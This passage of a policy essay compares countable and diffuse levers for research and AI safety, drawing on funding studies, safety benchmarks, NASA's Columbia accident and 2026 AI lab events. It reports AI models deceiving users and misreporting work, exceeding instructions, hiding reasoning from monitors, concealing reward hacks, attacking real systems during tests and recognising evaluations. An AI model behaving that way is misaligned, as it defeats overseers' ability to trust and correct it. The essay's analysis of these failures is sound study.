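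The study compared how each group's output changed after the appointments, giving more weight to the comparison scientists who most resembled the Howard Hughes group in field, career stage and past publications. The Howard Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked among the top 1 per cent by citations. They also produced more flops, papers that drew fewer citations than anything they had published before, as one would expect of people taking risks.

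Matching on past publications removes only the differences that show up in publications. The institute's reviewers also judged candidates' plans and promise, and if they were good at spotting who was about to make a discovery, the appointed scientists would have done better anyway. The institute also gave them prestige and generous resources, which may also have helped. A lottery among equally good finalists would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the institute did not hold one.

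The result is also weaker evidence against counting than it may seem, because NIH panels use expert judgement too. The two funders differ mainly in their patience, the freedom they give scientists and their tolerance of failure. The study also measures success by counting highly cited papers. Such a count would be risky as a basis for paying scientists, but it can still help a researcher compare funding schemes afterwards, since nobody in the 1990s was trying to do well in that comparison.

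### Factories and science in the CHIPS and Science Act

The US Congress *authorises* money by setting out what it may spend, and *appropriates* money by providing it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 did both, for different purposes. It appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $200 million, or 0.4 per cent, for a workforce and education fund. It also created a 25 per cent tax credit for chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025.

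The act authorised spending on most of its science programmes but did not provide the money. It authorised $81 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and much scientific training.

| Fiscal year | Authorised for the NSF ($ billion) | Appropriated ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
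| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.8 |

By 2026 the foundation was getting about half the authorised amount, and less than it had received in 2023. The shortfall over the four years comes to about $25 billion.

Mayhew's idea of credit claiming fits this pattern better than a preference for countable levers over diffuse ones, since both halves of the act consist of dollar amounts. A legislator can claim credit more visibly for a new factory than for a doctoral student's training. Other explanations involve no bias. Companies were unlikely to start building on a promise alone, so the factory money had to come at once. Congress often appropriates less than it authorises, and a 2023 agreement to limit federal spending squeezed research agencies along with others. The budget figures don't show that the factories took money that would otherwise have gone to science.

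### Safety scores that follow capability

AI safety research has its own countable output in *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks really measure general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse.

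| Benchmark (higher scores mean safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31% |
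| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 68 per cent on average, so the first three benchmarks are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A funder that paid for higher TruthfulQA scores could end up paying for a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it *safetywashing* when developers present such gains as progress on safety.

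The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of what to measure. A model is *calibrated* if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent. Another measure, which isolates the error in confidence, had a correlation with accuracy of only 20 per cent.

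A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better even if the improvement came from size. Ren and colleagues argue more narrowly that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve on its own. They add that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

The models in that study are now old, and later work complicates the result. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on its headline metric, higher than five of the 21 real models. R-Judge scores correlated strongly with general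 knowledge under one metric (0.71) but weakly under another (0.16) that measures only whether the model recognises harmless records. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the pattern vanished when Wang and colleagues had results for 18 models. This is a reason for caution about any correlation based on a couple of dozen models, including those in the 2024 study.

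Other replies are more hopeful about measuring safety separately from capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites a benchmark on which honesty does not rise with capability. It also finds, across 37 kinds of behaviour, that models which behave well in one respect tend to behave well in others. If that holds up, a single safety score might be meaningful. However, the three agent benchmarks that most of Wang and colleagues' models completed ranked the same models quite differently. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) notes that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by more than gains in general capability would predict, so some benchmarks do reflect the effects of safety work.

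*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the more basic objection that ranking models by conduct alone would not reveal which are more dangerous. A more capable model may score better than an older one on every test of good conduct and still be more dangerous, because it can help design a weapon and the older one could not.

### What the rewards displaced

Narrow patent claims and papers in weak journals are distortions of the activity that the funder paid for. The multitask model from the economics of employment also predicts that people will neglect work nobody pays for, and the neglect premise needs evidence of this second effect. These studies contain little of it, because they compare papers only with other papers and patents only with other patents. Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers describe capability work as safety research to attract grants,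 which would divert money from safety, but they did not trace any grants. Testing for neglect would require comparing how laboratories and funders divided their staff and money before and after a benchmark became popular.

If the rewards displaced anything, it was most likely publishing in Chinese. The rewards went almost entirely to papers in internationally indexed journals, most of them in English. Shu and colleagues report that the number of papers in the main database of Chinese journals began to fall in 2010, and that by 2019 Chinese researchers published more papers internationally than at home. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists reported evidence of human-to-human transmission in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and local health workers learned of it from the article. The public anger that followed helped bring about the 2020 reform.

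English has been displacing other languages in science since the Second World War, including in countries without cash rewards, so the bonuses probably explain only part of the shift. The work that lost out was also as easy to count as the work that replaced it. The government's remedy included a new quota requiring researchers to publish at least a third of their papers in Chinese journals.

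## Workforce, norms and research culture as means to AI safety

Governments lose little by neglecting diffuse levers if those levers would not make AI safer. The three that come up most often in debates about AI are the workforce, norms and research culture, and each works differently.

A *workforce* lever raises the number of people in government and AI companies who can spot a problem. Someone who has trained large models may notice that a test result looks too good, while an inspector without that experience would accept it. Much of this skill is tacit, so a manual is a poor substitute for experience.

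A *norm* is an industry-wide expectation about what a developer may build or release. It restrains a company when breaking it would hurt the company, for instance by driving away staff or customers.

*Research culture* means a laboratory's habits, such as reporting bad results, repeating a colleague's experiment and admitting that a safety method has failed. When someone notices a problem, these habits help bring it to the attention of people who can act on it.

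A simple model shows how the three fit together:

chance of stopping a dangerous release = chance that someone notices × chance that the warning reaches the top × chance that managers act

In an invented example, a company's staff notice the danger in 80 per cent of its dangerous releases, half of their warnings reach the top, and leaders stop the release in half of those cases. The company therefore stops 20 per cent of its dangerous releases. Hiring experts until someone always notices would raise that figure only to 25 per cent, while getting 90 per cent of warnings to the top would raise it to 36 per cent. In practice the steps also affect each other, because people look harder for problems when they expect someone to listen.

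### NASA before the loss of Columbia

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's organisational culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

In the terms of the model above, engineers noticed the foam strike, but the warning did not get through. NASA had a team to assess the strike. The Board thought the team was well led and had the right expertise, so lack of skill was not the main problem. But the team had a vague charter and little direct contact with the managers running the mission.

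NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The investigators found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, and that the organisation had come to tolerate foam strikes. NASA may well have believed what it told them, which makes the case more worrying for anyone who hopes to learn about a company's culture by asking its managers.

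NASA also had plenty of safety figures. In September 2001 a senior official testified that the agency had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. The shuttle had by then flown safely for 13 years, and it completed 87 missions between its return to flight after the 1986 Challenger accident and the loss of Columbia. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 50 on every flight, NASA would have had about a 17 per cent chance of flying 87 times without one.

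The Columbia Accident Investigation Board came close to describing crowding out. It wrote that independent checks had eroded in favour of detailed processes that produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus" but little effective communication. This is some of the best support for premise 4 so far, though the shrinking budget is a rival explanation. The Board found that the shuttle programme lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade, and that NASA's leaders responded by cutting the workforce and handing some safety oversight to contractors.

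NASA's earlier history counts against premise 4. After Challenger, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency created the office but withheld the authority, and safety offices at its field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. GAO auditors pointed out this serious weakness in 1990, 13 years before the Columbia accident, using little more than budgets and organisation charts. NASA never changed the arrangement, and its neglect can't be explained by the problem being invisible.

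Accident inquiries start from a failure and work backwards, so they leave out agencies that had equally bad habits but were luckier. The Columbia case therefore shows how a culture can let a known problem go uncorrected, but not how often this happens.

### Surveys of safety climate

Studies of many workplaces provide more evidence about frequency. They usually use a questionnaire to measure *safety climate*, employees' shared view of how much their employer values safety. Jeremy Beus and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies in a 2010 meta-analysis and found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its later injuries. On this scale, 0 means no relation and −1 means that a better climate always goes with fewer injuries.

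Suppose a researcher divides workplaces into a better and a worse half by climate. With a correlation of −0.24 between climate and injuries, roughly 42 per cent of the better half would have more injuries than the typical workplace, compared with 58 per cent of the worse half. That difference is useful across a whole industry but does little to predict injuries at any one company.

Part of the link between safety climate and injuries may exist because injuries worsen the climate. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted the climate somewhat better than the climate predicted future injuries, with a correlation of about −0.29. Workers who have seen a colleague get hurt probably think less of their employer's safety afterwards. A 2009 meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues found a stronger correlation, about −0.39, when researchers averaged the answers of a whole work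 group, but only about −0.14 for individuals' own impressions.

Data on safety climate and injuries often come from employees, which can bias the result in either direction. A worker who resents the company may report a poor climate and remember more injuries, which exaggerates the link between the two. In a workplace that punishes bad news, people hide their injuries, so a poor climate goes with few reported injuries and the link looks weaker than it is.

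These studies mostly cover places such as factories and hospitals, where accidents are common enough to count and the people who answer the survey are often the ones at risk. The worst harms from AI have no precedent and would fall largely on outsiders. NASA is a closer match, since it ran a complicated system that rarely failed. But NASA had no rival about to launch the same product, and it grounded the shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger disaster. By contrast, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

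### Staff, pay and departures

Nobody keeps an official count of AI safety researchers. In 2025, Stephen McAleese added up estimates for each known organisation and arrived at about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work. For comparison, LinkedIn listed about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. The comparison is rough, because some of the 600 work at those three companies and many of the 26,000 do not build models.

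Governments employ far fewer. The British AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies of its kind, had just over 100 technical staff in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, left that February. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

Lower pay makes it harder for government agencies to recruit. The ordinary American civil service scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, while Anthropic was advertising research posts at more than $300,000, excluding shares. Some people will accept less to do public service or to get access to classified work. But if an agency trains a tester for two years and the tester then leaves for a company, the company gets most of the benefit of that training.

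Immigration rules affect AI safety researchers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, when the worker was abroad. The measure was initially set to last a year. A company that pays a researcher $300,000 a year can afford the payment much more easily than a small non-profit can. Visa statistics do not separate safety researchers from other specialists, so the effect on safety work is hard to estimate.

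Departures and reorganisations are better documented than headcounts. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

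A resignation draws attention but can weaken the culture the person leaves behind. Suppose 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers would object to a reckless release, and ten of those 30 resign. If their replacements are not worried enough to object, only 20 objectors remain. Hubinger's choice to stay and speak openly avoids that loss, provided the employer tolerates it.

More staff would also not help much without methods that work. Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) on Coxon's resignation, said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Extra staff might find better methods, but that would take longer to help than using existing methods to spot faults.

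### Norms between competitors

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why safety norms among AI companies are fragile. Suppose two companies each have a risky model. If both wait to release, each gains 3. If only one releases, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both release, each gains 1. Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and end up with 1 instead of 3.

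A norm can change this by penalizing release. If staff resignations and lost customers would reduce a company's payoff by 3, releasing first brings in 2 instead of 5, and waiting becomes the better choice. But if the payoff for being first grows from 5 to 10, the same penalty no longer deters the company from releasing.

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported. OpenAI says it shares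 many of Anthropic's concerns. The employees' protest may have affected the terms of the deal, but it did not prevent OpenAI from making one.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026 seem to have drawn a similar lesson. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives, and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324.

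In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a count from the first evening, with the size of each workforce taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are a rare numerical measure of a norm, but they are hard to interpret. They probably understate support among researchers, because the workforce totals include other staff and thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. They also overstate how many employees would take a risk for the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so staff at both companies risked little by adding their names.

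Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, criticised the letter's wording as too soft. "Emerging risks" can mean models that break out of test environments or machines that replace humanity, and Soares suspected that readers and signatories would understand the phrase differently. Thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures. A widely accepted norm may therefore leave it largely unclear what anyone must do.

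OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed preparing to slow down, but in the weeks after the letter they did not agree on when a company should do it. In August OpenAI paused some work because its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposes a starting point for shared standards, including limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

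### The model OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a new model the company shelved "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it told users what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

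All three steps of the model worked here: testers found a problem, the people in charge heard about it, and they gave up a planned product. No state or European law set a numerical requirement that the AI model had failed to meet. This is good evidence that internal standards can change what a company releases.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence that these norms would hold when a lot of money is at stake. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so the company also had commercial reasons for the decision. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale the same month, which made an update easier to give up, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A tougher test would be a model that customers wanted but safety staff thought too dangerous to sell.

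Outsiders also cannot see where the bar was, so they would have trouble telling whether OpenAI had lowered it for the next model or the model had improved.

### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes internal debates at the two companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest internal models. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other staff said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

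Two dozen people would be about 0.15 per cent of the two companies' combined staff, and some of the sources may work elsewhere. People who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues, though some worried colleagues may stay silent out of fear. The article shows that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but not how common they are.

Sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. If so, even skilled staff will notice fewer problems as models improve, and encouraging staff to speak more frankly will not reveal the problems they miss.

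Keeping such models inside the company would satisfy a norm about release but would not remove the danger. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, though staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also came from internal testing. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model in order to improve security. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

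### Objections and replies

Diffuse levers can work slowly, and critics say they are too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Training an expert takes years, and NASA had still not fixed its safety offices 17 years after Challenger. Some habits change faster. Within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had tightened the isolation of its training systems and expanded its monitoring. But it took an incident to prompt that quick change, and a company cannot count on its first incident being small.

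Commercial pressure can also undo a norm. NASA reformed after Challenger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about odd results had all returned by the eve of the accident. OpenAI's 2025 risk framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause may be sensible for one company, but if every company has one, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

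Countable levers can also be reversed. The Trump administration dropped the worldwide chip quotas in 2025 before they took effect. A minister can abolish a threshold with a signature, but several hundred people who know how to test a model will still have that skill after an election, though they may be using it for a different employer.

The objection that companies can fake a good culture is harder to answer. A regulator who reads policies and interviews managers could easily hear what the Columbia investigators first heard. Requiring evidence would help. Before Challenger, NASA managers made a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. A *safety case* puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to set out a structured argument, with evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*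 calls for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI admits that full safety cases are still an aspiration.

A dishonest company could also write a persuasive safety case. Its employees are much harder to fool, and it was employees who talked to Mills. Whistleblower protection like California's therefore matters a great deal to a diffuse lever. Outside evaluators embedded in the company can play a similar role.

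### Which parts could be counted

Some parts of each lever have numbers that a regulator could collect. The danger lies mostly in turning them into targets.

| Lever | What to count | How a company could game it | A safer way to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Unfilled safety posts; how long staff stay | Give other jobs a safety title | Publish the figures but attach no money to them |
| Norms | Models delayed or blocked, with reasons | Shelve weak models it never meant to sell | Read the reasons and set no target |
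| Research culture | Days between a warning and a reply; planted faults that staff report | Send empty replies; warn staff about the test | Let outsiders plant the faults and read the replies |

An auditor could estimate what share of errors staff report by planting known errors in test records, which an ordinary incident total cannot show. If the auditor plants 20 errors and staff report 15, the reporting rate is 75 per cent, however many real errors there are. With only 20 planted errors, chance could easily move the result by ten points. Staff who know about the exercise might also look for planted errors and neglect real ones, so an auditor should do this rarely and without notice.

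A regulator can also check facts that are not amounts, such as who pays the safety staff and whether they can stop a release. In 2002 a task force on the shuttle proposed that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" NASA would need to certify a flight. The Columbia investigators thought the scheme imperfect but wanted an independent body with the power to halt a launch. According to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company already has a similar check, an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it internally.

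An outsider could confirm that such a check exists and count how often it has stopped a model. If it had stopped none after five years, the regulator would still have to find out whether the models were safe or the testers were afraid to fail one.

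## Which AI risks the countable levers miss

Premise 3 is that countable levers cover only some of the risks from AI. Hardly any lever covers every risk, so the premise is informative only if we know what a government would gain against each risk by lowering a compute threshold or tightening a chip limit.

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Power becomes *concentrated* if AI makes a few companies or officials too powerful for anyone to hold to account. *Gradual loss of human influence* happens when people hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until governments and companies no longer need people much and have little reason to serve them.

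| Risk | Training-compute threshold | Chip limit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of large models | Partly covers it: the developer must test and protect the model, but filters and monitoring do the protecting | Partly covers it: fewer groups can train such a model, but a customer can still misuse one |
| Misuse of small or distilled models | Hardly covers it: training takes too few operations | Hardly covers it: the finished model runs on ordinary computers |
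| Misalignment that tests do not detect | Hardly covers it: the threshold selects models for tests that miss the fault | Indirectly covers it, by slowing the growth of capability wherever the limit applies |
| Models used only inside a company | Partly covers it: the duties begin with training, not release, but the count says nothing about use | Hardly covers it: the leading American developers can buy the chips |
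| Concentration of power | Hardly covers it: the largest developers get more duties but can keep growing | Could help or harm: it holds back some powers and strengthens others |
| Harms from many interacting systems | Hardly covers it: the threshold applies to one model at a time | Hardly covers it: many small systems need few chips each |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Hardly covers it: small models can replace people too | Slightly covers it: scarce chips make it more expensive to replace people |

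### Where the counts stop

Of all AI risks, misuse of large models best suits a threshold on training operations, but the safeguards against it can fail without any change in that number. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for readers in computer security, describes a gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and the company then rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons higher than before. Checking how many operations the models took to train could not have revealed the gap.

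Both levers miss small models. Training the distilled 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about a tenth of the European compute threshold. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one gaming graphics card.

Regulating use instead of training does not close this gap. *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict what a model does while people use it. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but the ratings concern large commercial providers, not people who run a model at home. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model, and none of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. For some kinds of misuse, a government may do better to control the other things a criminal needs, for instance by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their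 orders.

A training threshold has an advantage for models that a company keeps to itself, because the duties do not depend on a release. But the training count does not show what the model does inside the company. *Beyond Training* reports that the EU's AI Act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions, but it is still unclear what the duties mean for a company that runs a model internally.

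Internal use matters partly because a company can use one model to build the next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it also found it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, basing this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in current models.

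That threshold concerns how much AI accelerates research, which is much harder for outsiders to check than a count of operations. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Whether a chip limit reduces the risk of concentrated power depends on whose power one fears. An American limit on exports to China weakens the Chinese government and Chinese companies relative to American ones, so someone who worries about American companies has less reason to welcome it. Compute is easy to regulate because few companies are involved, and a regulator can watch three developers more easily than thirty. But a government will find it harder to say no to three developers on which everyone depends.

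Systems that are harmless on their own can also cause harm when they interact. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Regulators traced this partly to one automated program that sold futures and to how other trading programs reacted. A limit on the computing power of any one program would not have helped.

The regulators still responded with a countable rule. Within weeks, exchanges began to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes, a measure that tracked the harm itself. This narrows premise 3 considerably, because a different count might catch some of the harms from interacting systems that counts of operations and chips miss. A count that tracks the gradual loss of human influence would be harder to find. A regulator could count the decisions that a bank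 leaves to software, but millions of trivial ones would far outnumber the few that matter.

### Numbers that missed the problem

Three cases from October 2026 concern misalignment, where developers and evaluators do have plenty of numbers.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it partly to catch *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but solutions that showed signs of a shortcut became 26 per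 cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned. If the total grew by 26 per cent, it would take 126 by the end and leave about 46 unmentioned. Someone who counted suspicious words would think the problem had more than halved, even though the number of unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

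The calculation is rough, because solutions that look like shortcuts are not always shortcuts. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the fall. Google cited the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A law that rewarded companies for fewer admitted shortcuts would encourage them to penalise those admissions.

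The second case concerns the evidence behind a low risk rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered is "very unlikely". Its four supporting arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the way the company trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

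Several moderate arguments can legitimately combine into a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at one to one and each argument cuts them by a factor of three. Four independent arguments cut them by a factor of 81, leaving a 1 in 82 chance. But if one misunderstanding would undermine all four, together they are little stronger than a single argument, and the chance is about 1 in 4. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could weaken more than one of the arguments.

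METR asked three of its researchers to review part of Anthropic's risk report, using only the company's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Someone who saw only the word "low" would not know that the main reason for it may disappear as models improve.

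The third case began with a routine test of hacking skills at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. No harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, did this in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. If both counts cover the same runs, the other models did it in one of 79 runs. A compute threshold puts any two models above it in the same class, even if one misbehaves far more often than the other.

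In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the targets as part of the exercise, for reasons that did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A test of the model's knowledge of right and wrong would therefore have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

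Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The distinction matters because awareness alone can improve test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 10 per cent of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 18 per cent of runs. If a later version recognises 80 per cent, they will see it in 4 per cent, although the model behaves the same outside tests. Awareness can also have the opposite effect, since Mythos 5's belief that the targets were simulated was associated with attacks.

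Still, the institute's security staff discovered the incident when they noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, and they contained it within about an hour. The amount of data leaving a network is easy to count, and it was useful here because it measured something the agents were doing at the time.

### Dai's argument about visible problems

If misalignment goes undetected, progress on the problems people can see may make things worse. Wei Dai argued this from four premises in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025).

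1. The leaders of AI companies and governments understand some safety problems but not others, which may be obscure, difficult or in a common blind spot.
2. Leaders are unlikely to release a model, or allow its release, while a problem they understand looks unsolved. Problems they do not understand won't hold them back.
3. Solving a problem that leaders understand therefore brings the release of powerful AI forward.
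4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the other problems.

Dai concludes that work on the most visible problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe and may make one more likely. In Dai's view, making a hidden problem understandable to leaders is almost as good as solving it, because they will then wait for a solution. Dai even prefers this to solving hidden problems directly, since a company may never use the solution to a problem it doesn't know it has.

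OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second premise. If the company had fixed the faults it knew about by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra, nothing else prevented the release, which is the sequence Dai describes. Nobody knows whether the newer model has serious unnoticed faults.

Commenters on the essay challenged the second premise more than any other. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competitive pressure would make leaders release a system even if someone showed them that it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic unsolved problems.

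Suppose a visible problem takes five years to solve, or three with extra researchers, and a hidden problem takes four. If leaders wait only for the visible problem to be solved, the extra researchers do harm by bringing the release forward from year five to year three, before the hidden problem is solved. But if a competitor would force a release in year three anyway, the extra researchers help, because one problem is left unsolved instead of two.

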